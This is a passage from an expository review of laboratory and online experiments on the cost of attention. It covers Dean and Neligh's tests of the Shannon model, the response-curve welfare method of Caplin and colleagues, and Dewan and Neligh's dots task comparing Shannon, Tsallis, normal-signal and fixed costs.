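Dean and Neligh found that the estimates at 5 and 95 points differed significantly at the 0.01 per cent level. Subjects behaved as if information became harder to acquire as the reward increased.

If κ were 7, subjects would be right more than 99 per cent of the time for 40 points, but they were right 71 per cent of the time. If κ were 86, they would be right only 51 per cent of the time for 5 points, but they were right 67 per cent of the time. No single κ fits both results, because subjects learned too much for the small reward relative to what they learned for the large ones.

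The cost bounds lead to the same conclusion. Under the Shannon model, reaching 67 per cent accuracy costs 0.059κ, and raising it to 75 per cent costs another 0.072κ. The first cost is at most 0.85 points, so κ can be at most about 14, but the second is at least 2.7 points, which requires a κ of at least 37.

One κ could fit both the lowest and highest rewards if subjects don't value chances of winning in proportion to their size, but the effect would have to be very large. A 95 per cent chance of winning $40 would have to be worth only about one and a half times as much to them as a 5 per cent chance.

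*Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (Caplin and Dean, 2013) had already reported that subjects responded less to the reward than the Shannon model implies.

### Testing the Shannon model on each person

Pooling people with different costs can itself make accuracy seem to rise too slowly with the reward, so it matters whether individuals' accuracy does too. Under the Shannon model, a graph of ln(P/(1 − P)) against the reward should be a straight line through the origin. For each subject and each pair of rewards, Dean and Neligh fitted such a line and tested whether accuracy at the higher reward was significantly above or below it.

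Four rewards make six pairs, or 312 comparisons for 52 subjects. Dean and Neligh left out those in which the subject was right less than half the time at the lower reward, because κ would then be negative. In 66 of the remaining 221 comparisons, accuracy responded to the reward significantly less than the model predicts, and in 8 it responded significantly more. The other 147 were compatible with the model.

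Twenty-one subjects were only ever too slow, 4 were only ever too fast, 2 were too slow in some comparisons and too fast in others, and 21 showed no significant departure. The pattern remains among subjects who satisfy both NIAS and NIAC, with 42 of their 178 comparisons too slow and 5 too fast. So the Shannon model fails even for people whose behaviour some cost function can explain. Tiredness is not the main reason for the pattern. In a comparison of the 40- and 70-point rewards that excludes the first block, 25 subjects still respond too slowly and 2 too quickly.

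The true imbalance may be a little smaller than these numbers suggest. A subject who guesses blindly for 5 points and counts the balls for 95 is responding quickly, but the comparison is excluded whenever the blind guesses happen to be right less than half the time. Dean's lecture notes, which use accuracy at 5 points to predict accuracy at 95, also give a less one-sided count, with 44 per cent of subjects responding significantly too slowly and 19 per cent too quickly. Slow responses are still more common in both counts.

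### Two ways to make the cost rise faster

The slope of the cost equals the reward at the best accuracy, so to explain the pooled data, the slope has to be 19 times as large at 75 per cent accuracy as at 67 per cent. The slope of the Shannon cost is only about 1.6 times as large. Dean and Neligh tried two ways of making the slope increase faster, each with one additional parameter.

One way is to raise mutual information to a power:

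cost = κ × (mutual information)^σ.

With σ = 1 this is the Shannon model. With σ above 1, each additional unit of information costs more than the last, as if a person's attention were a factory with rising costs. For the guessing task, the optimal accuracy satisfies

w = κσ I^(σ − 1) ln(P/(1 − P)),

where *I* is the mutual information at accuracy *P*. The expression κσ I^(σ − 1) takes the place of the constant κ in the Shannon formula, and grows as the subject learns more.

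We can work out roughly how large σ must be. Mutual information is about 0.059 at 67 per cent accuracy and 0.131 at 75 per cent, 2.2 times as much. The logarithm accounts for a factor of 1.6 of the required 19, so the information term must account for the remaining factor of 12, which requires an exponent σ of about 4. Dean and Neligh's estimate, which uses all four rewards, is 4.23. At that value, learning twice as much costs about 19 times as much.

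The other way is to replace Shannon entropy with *generalised entropy*, a family of measures that the economist Anthony Shorrocks developed in 1980 for studying inequality. Caplin and Dean had proposed costs of this kind in their 2013 paper. The resulting cost is posterior-separable, with the convex function

T(γ) = [(1/n) Σ (nγ(θ))^(2 − ρ) − 1] / [(ρ − 1)(ρ − 2)],

where *n* is the number of states and ρ is the new parameter. The formula doesn't work at ρ = 1 or ρ = 2, but it has a limit at each of these values. At ρ = 1 the limit gives the Shannon cost. At ρ = 0 the formula gives the squared-probability cost described earlier. For the guessing task with two states, the optimal accuracy satisfies

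w = [κ/(ρ − 1)] × [(2(1 − P))^(1 − ρ) − (2P)^(1 − ρ)].

When ρ is large, the second term in the square brackets is tiny, and the slope depends almost entirely on the chance of a mistake, 1 − P. Dean and Neligh estimate ρ at 13.41. At that value, reducing the chance of a mistake from 30 to 27 per cent multiplies the slope by 3.7, compared with 1.2 under the Shannon model. With ρ at 13.41, doubling the reward therefore reduces the chance of a mistake by only about a twentieth, for example from 30 to 28.4 per cent.

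### How well the repairs fit

Dean and Neligh's estimates of κ are 28.82 for the Shannon model, 7,728 for the power cost and 0.16 for generalised entropy. These numbers are not comparable because κ multiplies a different quantity in each model. They appear to be in dollars, with one probability point counting as 40 cents. If so, the Shannon estimate equals about 72 points, which is the value that best fits the pooled choices. The estimates then imply the following accuracies.

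| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | Shannon | Power | Generalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 64% | 72% | 72% |
| 70 | 72% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 95 | 75% | 79% | 74% | 74% |

The Shannon curve is much too steep, while the other two are almost exactly right. Dean and Neligh compared the models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), two scores that fall as the fit improves and rise with additional parameters, so lower is better.

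| Cost function | Additional parameter | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | None | 372 | 379 |
| Power | σ = 4.23 | 41 | 55 |
| Generalised entropy | ρ = 13.41 | 42 | 56 |

The improvement in fit is far larger than the penalty for an additional parameter, and formal tests reject the Shannon model in favour of either alternative at the 0.01 per cent level. Both alternatives are also consistent with the cost bounds. The estimated cost of going from 67 to 75 per cent accuracy is 3.4 points under the power model and 3.7 under the generalised entropy model.

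But we can't tell from these data which alternative is better. Each has two parameters to fit four smoothly rising accuracies, and both were already available because earlier subjects' accuracy had risen more slowly with rewards than the Shannon model predicts. A good fit here is therefore only weak evidence for either. The two costs make different predictions when the prior changes, because generalised entropy, unlike a power of mutual information, is posterior-separable.

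We should also be careful about reading the estimates as a description of anyone's mind. Under the power estimate, being certain of the answer would cost about 4,100 points, about 40 times the value of the prize. Under the generalised entropy estimate, the cost would be infinite. Yet some subjects were right nearly every time for a reward of 5 points, so they clearly didn't have these costs.

When Dean and Neligh fitted the models to each person separately and compared them by AIC, the Shannon model was best for 29 per cent of subjects, the power cost for 19 per cent, generalised entropy for 23 per cent, and a model in which the person learns nothing for the remaining 29 per cent. Many in this last group answered very quickly and almost always placed the same bet. The two models with a faster-rising cost therefore describe about two-fifths of the subjects best, which is more than the Shannon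 model does but less than the pooled results would suggest.

### Equations instead of balls

All of this evidence comes from one visual task. The published version of the study also includes an arithmetic task, which Caplin and colleagues describe in their re-analysis. The 55 subjects saw seven equations and had to say whether three or four of them were correct. A right answer was worth either 5 or 95 probability points.

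Subjects were right about 83 per cent of the time when the reward was 5 points and 84 per cent when it was 95, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The pooled choices satisfy NIAS and NIAC, but with only two rewards and such similar accuracies, NIAC is an even weaker test than it was in the experiment with the balls.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that the reward had little effect because subjects were already doing well at 5 points and had little room to improve. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't reconcile the results with the Shannon model. An accuracy of 83 per cent for 5 points implies a κ of about 3, and with that κ subjects should have been right practically every time for 95 points. They got about one question in six wrong, which implies a κ of about 57.

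The cost bounds are not much help here either. If the gain of about one and a half percentage points was real, it must have cost between 0.1 and 1.5 points. Perhaps most people check the equations whatever the reward and make a few slips, while others never check. In that case checking could still be costly, but varying the reward between 5 and 95 points would rarely change whether someone checks.

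## Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov: measuring cost and welfare from the response curve

Dean and Neligh estimated the cost of accuracy by fitting formulas to data from four reward levels, and two different formulas fitted about equally well. A researcher who knew a subject's accuracy at every reward could calculate the cost directly from this response curve, without assuming a formula. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018) showed how in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, and tried the method on an online guessing task with seven rewards. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2020.

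### The subject as a firm

The method treats a subject as economists treat a firm that has to accept the market price. The reward *w* is the price, accuracy *P* is the firm's output, and the response curve is its supply curve. The subject's gross payoff, *w* × *P*, corresponds to the firm's revenue, and the information cost corresponds to the firm's costs. Subtracting the information cost from the gross payoff leaves the subject's net payoff, or welfare, which corresponds to profit.

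A firm expands until the last unit costs as much to make as it sells for, so its supply curve shows the cost of each successive unit. Likewise, if a subject reaches 70 per cent accuracy at a reward of 40 points, the last percentage point of accuracy must have cost about 0.4 points. Adding up the cost of each percentage point gives the total cost.

On a graph with the reward along the bottom and accuracy up the side, this total is the area between the curve and the accuracy axis. The gross payoff is a rectangle *w* wide and *P* high. What remains of the rectangle is the area under the curve, and this is the net payoff:

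net payoff = ∫ P(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = w,

cost = w P(w) − net payoff.

We can also get the net payoff directly. If the reward rises by a very small amount, a subject who changes nothing gains *P* times the increase on average. Adjusting accuracy adds almost nothing, because the subject had already balanced the benefit of a little more accuracy against its cost. The net payoff therefore grows at the rate *P* as the reward rises, and adding up this growth from a reward of zero gives the area under the curve.

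If a subject's accuracy is 0.5 + *w*/200 at a reward of *w* points, then at 60 points accuracy is 0.8 and the gross payoff is 60 × 0.8 = 48. The area between the curve and the accuracy axis is a triangle with base 0.3 and height 60, so the cost is ½ × 0.3 × 60 = 9. The net payoff is 48 − 9 = 39, compared with 30 for a blind guess. Integrating accuracy from 0 to 60 gives the same net payoff, 0.5 × 60 + 60²/400 = 30 + 9 = 39.

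A second subject might be right 80 per cent of the time at every reward, however small, because a glance is enough. At 60 points this subject also has a gross payoff of 48, but has no attention cost to subtract from it. Anyone who saw only the 60-point trials would think the two subjects equally well off.

Dewan and Neligh had already derived this result for guessing tasks. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues extended it to any decision problem by scaling all the payoffs together and measuring output as the average payoff per unit of reward. Their proof doesn't require a smooth curve, but where the curve jumps, we can't tell exactly what the accuracies in between would have cost. If a subject goes straight from glancing to counting everything as the reward rises, we know only that those accuracies would have cost at least as much as a mixture of glancing and counting.

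### Sevens and nines

In the experiment, each screen showed 24 polygons with seven, eight, nine or ten sides. Subjects had to say whether more of them had seven sides or nine, and both answers were equally likely to be right. The other polygons were decoys. Without them, a subject could have counted the seven-sided polygons and subtracted from 24 to get the number with nine sides.

The researchers set the difficulty by making one shape outnumber the other by 1, 2, 3 or 6, and each subject saw only one of these differences. Individual screens had no time limit, and subjects learned their results only at the end.

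Each subject answered 40 questions, with the reward for a right answer shown at the top of the screen.

| Reward in points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A perfect score was 200 points, and guessing would earn 100 on average. Each point above 100 added one percentage point to the chance of winning a $10 prize, so someone with 167 points had a 67 per cent chance. Scores of 100 or less won nothing. To run a lottery that subjects would trust, the researchers had them stop a clock on their own computer and used the last two digits of the milliseconds as the random number.

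Every question counted towards the prize, so a point was worth 10 cents on average and the largest reward was worth $3.20. In Dean and Neligh's laboratory the largest reward was worth 19 cents.

The subjects were 814 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many clicked through without looking, and 95 of them finished all 40 questions in under a minute. This may have been a sensible choice, because a blind guesser could win the prize by luck. By a rough calculation, the chance was about 11 per cent, which made a minute's clicking worth over a dollar on average.

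Caplin, Csaba and colleagues based their main estimates on the 402 subjects who spent at least five minutes on the questions. Their pooled choices satisfy NIAS and don't contradict NIAC, since accuracy never fell significantly as the reward rose. Caplin, Martin and colleagues later used data from the same experiment to test whether attention has a fixed capacity.

### Accuracy and cost at each difficulty

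To get a curve from seven rewards, the researchers fitted a logit model with a log transform of the reward:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(w + 1).

Both α and β depend on the task's difficulty. For the hardest task, α is 0.357 and β is 0.235. For the easiest, α is 1.097 and β is 0.425. These estimates imply the following accuracies.

| Difference between the shapes | No reward | 1 point | 8 points | 32 points |
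|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 63% | 71% | 76% |
| 2 | 63% | 68% | 77% | 84% |
| 3 | 68% | 72% | 80% | 86% |
| 6 | 75% | 80% | 88% | 93% |

The Shannon model makes the left side of the equation proportional to the reward itself, with no logarithm and no α. On the hardest task, a κ of about 2 fits the accuracy at 1 point, and a κ of about 27 fits the accuracy at 32 points. The accuracy of Dean and Neligh's subjects also rose too slowly with the reward for a single κ to fit, so the pattern isn't peculiar to coloured balls or to student subjects.

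To compare costs, Caplin, Csaba and colleagues asked what it would take to earn a gross payoff of 20 points at each difficulty.

| Difference between the shapes | Reward needed | Accuracy | Cost in points | Net payoff in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 | 76% | 1.09 | 18.91 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 82% | 1.08 | 18.92 |
| 3 | 23.7 | 84% | 0.92 | 19.08 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 92% | 0.77 | 19.23 |

Caplin, Csaba, Leahy and Nov conclude that the cost of attention rises with the difficulty of the task. At 10 cents a point, their estimates run from about 8 cents a question on the easiest task to 11 cents on the hardest.

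These costs are small partly because the method assumes that whatever subjects do for no reward is free. Raising accuracy from 59 to 76 per cent on the hardest task costs 1.09 points, and raising it from 75 to 92 per cent on the easiest costs 0.77 points. The difference in difficulty shows up mostly in the accuracy that subjects reach without pay, which the method counts as free.

The comparison also gives people with harder tasks a larger reward, which alone leads them to spend more on accuracy. If we instead use the fitted curves to compare everyone at a reward of 32 points, the costs are about 1.3, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 points from the hardest task to the easiest, so the two hardest swap places in the cost ranking. The net payoffs are 23.2, 25.3, 26.2 and 28.7. A harder task clearly leaves people worse off, but nearly all of the loss comes from being wrong more often rather than from the higher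 cost of attention.

### How secure the estimates are

The logit curve understates how much accuracy rises when the reward goes from nothing to a single point. On the hardest task, observed accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points, while the fitted curve rises by only 4. At three of the four difficulties, that first point produced more than 60 per cent of the total gain in accuracy between no reward and 32 points. Because the curve attributes some of this early gain to larger rewards, it overstates the cost of accuracy that people supply for one point.

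We can check how much this matters by bounding the cost of each observed gain in accuracy, as in the earlier experiments, without fitting a curve. In the table below, we treat the few small falls in accuracy as no change.

| Difference between the shapes | Cost at 32 points from the fitted curve | Minimum from observed gains | Maximum from observed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
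| 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

For the two hardest tasks, the fitted cost is more than twice the maximum the bounds allow. The bounds also don't support the conclusion that harder tasks have higher costs, since the two hardest tasks have the lowest maximum costs.

The bounds are imprecise because each subject answered only two questions worth 32 points. The hardest task has 224 such answers, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A gain of 3 percentage points between the two largest rewards would cost between 0.5 and 1 reward point, so chance alone could change how the four difficulties rank by cost. The published costs have no standard errors. I would trust them as a rough indication that extra accuracy cost around a reward point or less, but not as a ranking of the difficulties.

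The choice of whom to include matters even more. The researchers found the same qualitative pattern with cut-offs of 1, 2 and 12 minutes, but very different estimates. On the hardest task, reaching 67 per cent accuracy takes a reward of 32 points with a one-minute cut-off, 4 points with five minutes, and less than 1 point with twelve.

In the first version of the working paper, Caplin, Csaba and colleagues called total time their best proxy for inattention. In the revised version, they suggest instead that those who clicked through may have found attention prohibitively costly. If so, dropping them removes the people with the highest attention costs, and the estimates describe only the half of the sample who found the task worth some effort.

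### Attention or time?

Caplin, Csaba and colleagues also compared the estimated costs with how long people took to answer. Across the combinations of difficulty and reward, cost correlated at 0.88 with the median time per question and 0.80 with the mean time. Accuracy correlated less closely with time, at 0.56 for the median and 0.44 for the mean. The researchers see time as an input to attention, much as labour is an input to production.

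The high correlation between estimated cost and time taken mostly confirms that people took longer when more was at stake. Under the fitted curves, the cost depends mainly on the reward and hardly at all on the difficulty. At 8 points, for example, it is about 0.3 points for both the hardest and the easiest task. Anything that rises steadily with the reward would be highly correlated with a cost like this. The result is still encouraging, since the cost estimates use no data on how long each answer took.

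It also leaves open what made the extra time costly. Looking at polygons may be tiring, or people may have wanted to move on to another paid task. For someone who could earn, say, $6 an hour elsewhere, a minute is worth 10 cents, or one point, which is about the estimated cost of earning 20 points gross. If the larger reward kept people looking for an extra minute, the value of their time could account for the whole estimate.

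This makes no difference to the theory, because anything a subject gives up to learn belongs in the cost, but it matters if we want to use the estimate elsewhere. A cost that reflects outside earnings should rise when better-paid work is available and nearly disappear for people who can't leave early. Dean and Neligh's subjects couldn't leave early, and most still made many mistakes. This suggests that time isn't the only cost, although their rewards were also much smaller.

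The distinction may be less sharp than it seems. Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav (2018), in *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance*, discuss the idea that mental effort is costly because the mind can't do several demanding tasks at once. On this view, the cost of attention is the value of whatever else a person could have been thinking about, so attention is costly even in a laboratory with nothing else to do.

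Time is an imperfect measure of attention. Subjects in the polygon experiment answered faster in later rounds with no loss of accuracy, so with practice they accomplished more per second. People also differ in how much they accomplish in the same amount of time. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, ran an online task with 225 orange and purple balls and recorded time and accuracy as separate measures of attention. More accurate subjects were better at recognising that higher pay makes other people more accurate, but subjects who took longer were not. The researchers interpret this as a sign that accuracy partly reflects ability.

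To separate the cost of effort from the value of time, an experimenter would have to vary what people could earn by finishing early while holding the reward for a right answer fixed. The polygon experiment varied only the reward and the difficulty.

### What the method needs

The calculation requires rewards measured in units of equal value to the subject. The polygon experiment meets this requirement reasonably well by rewarding subjects in probability points. Because subjects didn't know their running score, moderate departures from expected utility also average out.

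The rule that scores below 100 win nothing is a small flaw. A subject who is right three-quarters of the time has about a 2 per cent chance of scoring below 100, so the rule hardly affects the attentive group. It roughly halves the value of an extra point for a subject who guesses blindly.

The method also needs many reward levels, including small ones. Dasaratha and He used two, $0.05 and $1.25 for each right answer, and found accuracies of 63 and 69 per cent. If we treat their 600 subjects as one person who values each dollar equally, the extra accuracy cost between 0.3 and 7.5 cents. Without a formula for the curve, we can't narrow this range.

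The method also underestimates cost if people like being right. If a right answer is worth 5 points to a subject even when it pays nothing, the true reward is always 5 points higher than the stated one. On the hardest task, this would add 5 × 0.17 = 0.85 points to the estimated cost of 1.09, and the estimated cost of reaching 59 per cent accuracy for no pay would no longer be zero.

Musslick and colleagues, who developed a similar method for recovering costs by integration, used simulations to study such errors. They created 100 artificial subjects with known costs and varied the reward from $0 to $1 in one-cent steps. The method recovered the costs almost perfectly when the researchers knew how practised each subject was, how much each cared about money and how much each valued being right for its own sake. When they wrongly assumed that two subjects were alike in these respects, the estimates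 could even rank the subjects' costs in the wrong order. Within the ranges they simulated, differences in practice and in the value of money distorted the estimates more than differences in how much subjects valued being right.

Finally, the method assumes that subjects optimise, stopping when further effort is no longer worth the added reward. It infers the cost of accuracy entirely from how accuracy changes with the reward. Someone who studies every screen for thirty seconds out of habit, whatever the reward, has a flat response curve. The area between that curve and the accuracy axis is zero, so the method would put the cost of their effort at zero.

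## Dewan and Neligh: five states and a hundred rewards

To infer the cost of attention from a response curve, we need to know the curve's shape between the rewards the experimenter used. In the ball task with four rewards, a subject who switches from glancing to counting at exactly 50 points can look the same as one whose accuracy climbs steadily from 40 points to 70. Dewan and Neligh left almost no such gaps, because their subjects faced every whole-number reward from 1 to 100 points. Their subjects also had to find the right answer among five rather than two.

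### The dots task

Eighty-one subjects took part at Columbia University. Each screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots in random positions, with each number equally likely, and the subject had to say how many there were. Subjects saw only the reward for three seconds before the dots appeared. They had no time limit and learned their results only at the end.

Each subject answered 100 of these questions, one at each reward. The 50 odd-numbered rewards came first, in random order, followed by the 50 even-numbered ones, so both halves covered the same range. Each subject also answered 100 questions about angles, either before or after the dots.

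The computer then drew one dots question and one angle question for payment. Subjects earned probability points towards a prize, which was $10 for 41 subjects and $20 for the other 40. A right answer to the 100-point dots question was therefore worth 10 or 20 cents on average.

Subjects were more accurate and took longer when the reward was larger. A straight line fitted to the pooled answers rises from about 43 per cent accuracy at the smallest rewards to a little over 70 per cent at the largest, compared with 20 per cent for a blind guess. The average time per question rose from about 14 seconds to 32. In the ball task, accuracy had risen by only 8 percentage points as the reward went from 5 to 95 points.

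### What five states add

With two equally likely states, the Shannon cost and several alternatives are hard to tell apart because their response curves all flatten from the start. With five, the Shannon curve is S-shaped, while the curves for some of the alternatives still flatten from the start.

The Shannon model also determines how fast beliefs must respond to rewards. A state's probability after a bet on it, divided by its probability after a bet on any other state, must equal exp(w/κ). Each additional κ points of reward therefore multiplies this ratio by about 2.7, whatever the starting reward. *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* (Csaba, 2021) describes this as a constant elasticity of attention and proposes a cost with one more parameter that lets the elasticity vary. With a hundred closely spaced rewards, researchers can look for departures from constant elasticity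 across the whole range of rewards.

### How each cost shapes the response curve

Dewan and Neligh worked out the response curves for several costs that economists often assume.

One is based on *Tsallis entropy*, which the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988. It generalises Shannon entropy with a parameter *q*:

H(γ) = [1 − Σ γ(θ)^q] / (q − 1).

As *q* approaches 1, this becomes Shannon entropy. If the information cost is κ times the expected fall in Tsallis entropy, then reaching accuracy *P* in the guessing task costs

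C(P) = κ [P^q + (n − 1)^(1 − q) (1 − P)^q − n^(1 − q)] / (q − 1).

Setting the slope of this cost equal to the reward gives

w = [κq/(q − 1)] × [P^(q − 1) − ((1 − P)/(n − 1))^(q − 1)].

With three or more states, the shape of the response curve depends on *q*:

| Value of *q* | Shape of the response curve | Does a finite reward produce 100% accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | S-shaped | No |
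| 1 (Shannon) | S-shaped (logistic) | No |
| Between 1 and 2 | S-shaped | Yes |
| 2 | Straight line | Yes |
| Between 2 and 3 | Inverse S: flattens, then steepens | Yes |
| 3 or more | Concave: flattens all the way | Yes |

Where accuracy does reach 100 per cent, it does so at a reward of κq/(q − 1).

Another cost treats the subject's impression of the screen as a noisy measurement. The subject gets a reading drawn from a normal distribution centred on the true number of dots, and guesses the possible number closest to it. If the reading has a standard deviation of *s* dots, accuracy is

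P = [8Φ(1/(2s)) − 3]/5,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. A standard deviation of one dot gives 51 per cent accuracy, and half a dot gives 75 per cent.

The subject's cost is proportional to precision, 1/*s*², so halving the standard deviation *s* quadruples the cost. When *s* is large, the gain in accuracy is proportional to 1/*s*, so a rough first impression costs very little relative to the accuracy it adds. The response curve is therefore steepest at the smallest rewards and flattens as rewards rise.

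A *fixed cost* works differently. The subject gets some accuracy for free and can pay a single fee to get more, with nothing in between. Suppose a glance is free and gives 30 per cent accuracy, while counting costs 30 points and gives 80 per cent. Counting is worthwhile if

0.8w − 30 ≥ 0.3w,

which means a reward of at least 60 points. At 50 points, glancing earns 15 and counting earns 40 − 30 = 10. At 70 points, glancing earns 21 and counting earns 56 − 30 = 26. The response curve is flat at 30 per cent, jumps to 80 per cent at a reward of 60, and is flat again. In general, the jump comes where the reward equals the fee divided by the gain in accuracy.

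The table below compares these curves for five states, using illustrative parameters: κ = 30 for the Shannon cost, κ = 50 for the Tsallis cost with *q* = 2, κ = 75 for the Tsallis cost with *q* = 4, and a cost of 4/*s*² for a normal signal.

| Reward in points | Shannon | Tsallis, *q* = 2 | Tsallis, *q* = 4 | Normal signals | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
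| 10 | 26% | 28% | 47% | 32% | 30% |
| 25 | 37% | 40% | 63% | 48% | 30% |
| 50 | 57% | 60% | 79% | 64% | 30% |
| 75 | 75% | 80% | 91% | 73% | 80% |
| 100 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 80% |

Accuracy can also jump without a fee if each percentage point costs less than the one before. A subject who finds it worthwhile to start learning will then also find it worthwhile to finish, so accuracy goes from a blind guess to certainty. Dewan and Neligh prove that a continuous, convex cost, where each further bit of accuracy costs more than the last, can't produce a jump. A jump in the response curve is therefore evidence against such a cost.

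### Why a jump matters

Dewan and Neligh illustrate the practical difference with an investor who pays an expert to choose among several projects, only one of which will succeed. Suppose there are five equally likely projects, the successful one pays 100, and the expert can identify it for a fixed cost of 40. The investor pays the expert only if the chosen project succeeds. A payment of 50 is just enough to make research worthwhile, since the expert earns 50 − 40 = 10 by doing the research and an average of 10 by guessing blindly. The investor then keeps the other 50.

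If the investor thinks the research costs 39, they will offer 48.75. The expert then guesses blindly, and the investor's average return falls to (100 − 48.75)/5 = 10.25. With a smooth response curve, this small mistake would do little harm, because the expert would be only slightly less accurate.

### Sorting the subjects

Each reward appears only once, so a subject's measured accuracy at each reward is either 0 or 100 per cent. This makes it harder than usual to test whether any cost function fits the subject. Taken literally, NIAC would require a subject to be wrong at every reward up to some threshold and right at every reward above it.

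Dewan and Neligh instead fitted each subject's answers with a smooth curve, once freely and once with the restriction that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. The restriction made the fit significantly worse for only 4 of the 81 subjects. (For one of the other 77, the calculation failed and they used a simpler test.)

To test NIAS, they pooled each subject's answers across rewards and checked whether each guess was right more often than any other number would have been. A subject who regularly counts one dot too many can fail this test, because they would do better to subtract one from every answer. Seven subjects had statistically significant failures. Without feedback, a subject cannot easily discover such an error, so failing NIAS here may reflect faulty counting rather than a poor use of known information.

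Seventy subjects passed both tests. Dewan and Neligh then checked whether these subjects became more accurate as the reward rose. They tested for an upward trend over all 100 rewards, over the lower 50 and over the upper 50, and counted a subject as responsive if any of the three trends was significant at the 5 per cent level. Forty-two subjects were responsive. Because each subject had three chances to pass, one whose accuracy did not depend on the reward could be counted as responsive up to 15 per cent of the time, so a few of the 42 may not have responded to the reward.

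| | Subjects | Share of the group tested |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 81 | |
| Consistent with some cost function | 70 | 86% of 81 |
| Also responsive to the reward | 42 | 60% of 70 |
| Also tested as having no jump | 13 | 31% of 42 |

As in the ball task, many more subjects passed NIAS and NIAC than gave positive evidence of a trade-off between reward and effort. Just over half of all subjects passed both tests and also gave such evidence.

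### The test for a jump

The last row of the table needs careful reading because no finite set of answers can prove that a curve jumps. A steep enough smooth curve fits just as well. For each responsive subject, Dewan and Neligh compared a step from one accuracy to another with a smooth S-shaped curve of any steepness. The step is the limit of the smooth curve as it becomes infinitely steep.

Dewan and Neligh took the jump as the null hypothesis. They classified a subject as having a continuous, convex cost only if the smooth curve fitted significantly better than the step, and 13 of the 42 subjects met this test. The other 29 may have jumps, or they may have smooth curves that are hard to detect from a hundred right-or-wrong answers.

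In Dewan and Neligh's simulations of smooth curves, the test ruled out a jump in 60 per cent of samples when accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 per cent over nearly the whole range of rewards, but in only 32 per cent when the same rise took place over about 45 points. Failure to rule out a jump is therefore weak evidence that there is one.

The test can also miss a real jump. When simulated accuracy rose abruptly from 20 to 60 per cent at a reward of 50 points, the test wrongly ruled out a jump in 68 per cent of samples. This error was much less common with larger jumps, but it makes even the count of 13 subjects with apparently smooth curves uncertain.

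### Which cost fits whom

Dewan and Neligh next fitted nine response curves to each of the 42 responsive subjects. The nine were the four types above, a flat line, a sloping line, two polynomials, and a pair of sloping lines with a jump between them. For each subject, they chose the curve with the lowest AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. Four of the nine curves were best for at least one subject.

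| Cost | Parameters | Subjects best fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1 | 19 (45%) |
| Fixed cost | 3 | 10 (24%) |
| Tsallis | 2 | 7 (17%) |
| Normal signals | 1 | 6 (14%) |

Since the Shannon cost is a Tsallis cost with *q* = 1, 26 of the 42 subjects have costs in the Tsallis family. Ten subjects have a fixed cost, far fewer than the 29 for whom the earlier test could not rule out a jump. This is another reason not to count all 29 as jumping.

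The Shannon model fits best for the largest number of people, but not on average. Its mean AIC across the 42 subjects is 116.0, compared with 114.1 for a fixed cost and 113.7 for Tsallis. It fits badly for people whose accuracy jumps, whereas the fixed-cost model's step is often a tolerable approximation to a logistic curve. Dewan and Neligh suggest the Tsallis cost as a compromise for anyone who wants one cost function for everybody.

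They also ran the dots task online with 118 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each answered 200 questions for prizes of $3 or $5. Only 72 gave answers consistent with some cost function, and 28 of those were responsive. The Shannon model fit best for 17 of the 28, a fixed cost for 8, a flat line for 2 and normal signals for 1. A Tsallis cost with *q* different from 1 was not the best fit for anyone.

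Dewan and Neligh also used a Bayesian model to estimate the probability that each type of curve was the right one for each laboratory subject, and the results were less clear-cut. The average probability was 20 to 27 per cent for the Tsallis curve and 12 to 25 per cent for the Shannon curve, depending on the prior distributions. It was 18 to 29 per cent for a cubic polynomial, which was not best for anyone by AIC, and only about 2 per cent for normal signals. I therefore have more confidence in the finding that people differ a good deal than in the finding that four cost functions are enough to describe them.

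### One trial per reward

Using each reward once spreads the evidence evenly, which helps to show where a curve bends or jumps. But because no reward repeats, accuracy at any one reward is unknown without a fitted curve. Dewan and Neligh compared their design with one that uses only ten rewards, from 10 to 100 points, ten times each. They simulated 100 subjects for each of several costs and counted how often AIC identified the right type.

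| True cost of the simulated subjects | Right type with 100 rewards, once each | Right type with 10 rewards, ten times each |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, κ = 30 | 87% | 9% |
| Shannon, κ = 10 | 3% | 0% |
| Tsallis, *q* = 2, κ = 75 | 15% | 84% |
| Fixed, jump from 20% to 80% at 50 points | 86% | 84% |
| Fixed, jump from 20% to 40% at 25 points | 2% | 0% |
| Normal signals, 4.5/*s*² | 95% | 21% |

Large jumps are easy to recognise with either design, but small ones are not. In the design with 100 rewards, 84 per cent of the subjects who jumped from 20 to 40 per cent looked like Shannon subjects. Shannon subjects can also be misclassified. With κ = 10, their curve rises so quickly that AIC classified 96 per cent of the simulated subjects as having a fixed cost.

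The count of Shannon subjects relative to Tsallis ones is especially unreliable, because the simulations suggest that either design strongly biases the classification towards one of the two models. With 100 rewards, AIC classified 81 per cent of the Tsallis subjects in the table as Shannon. With ten rewards, it classified 87 per cent of the Shannon subjects with κ = 30 as Tsallis.

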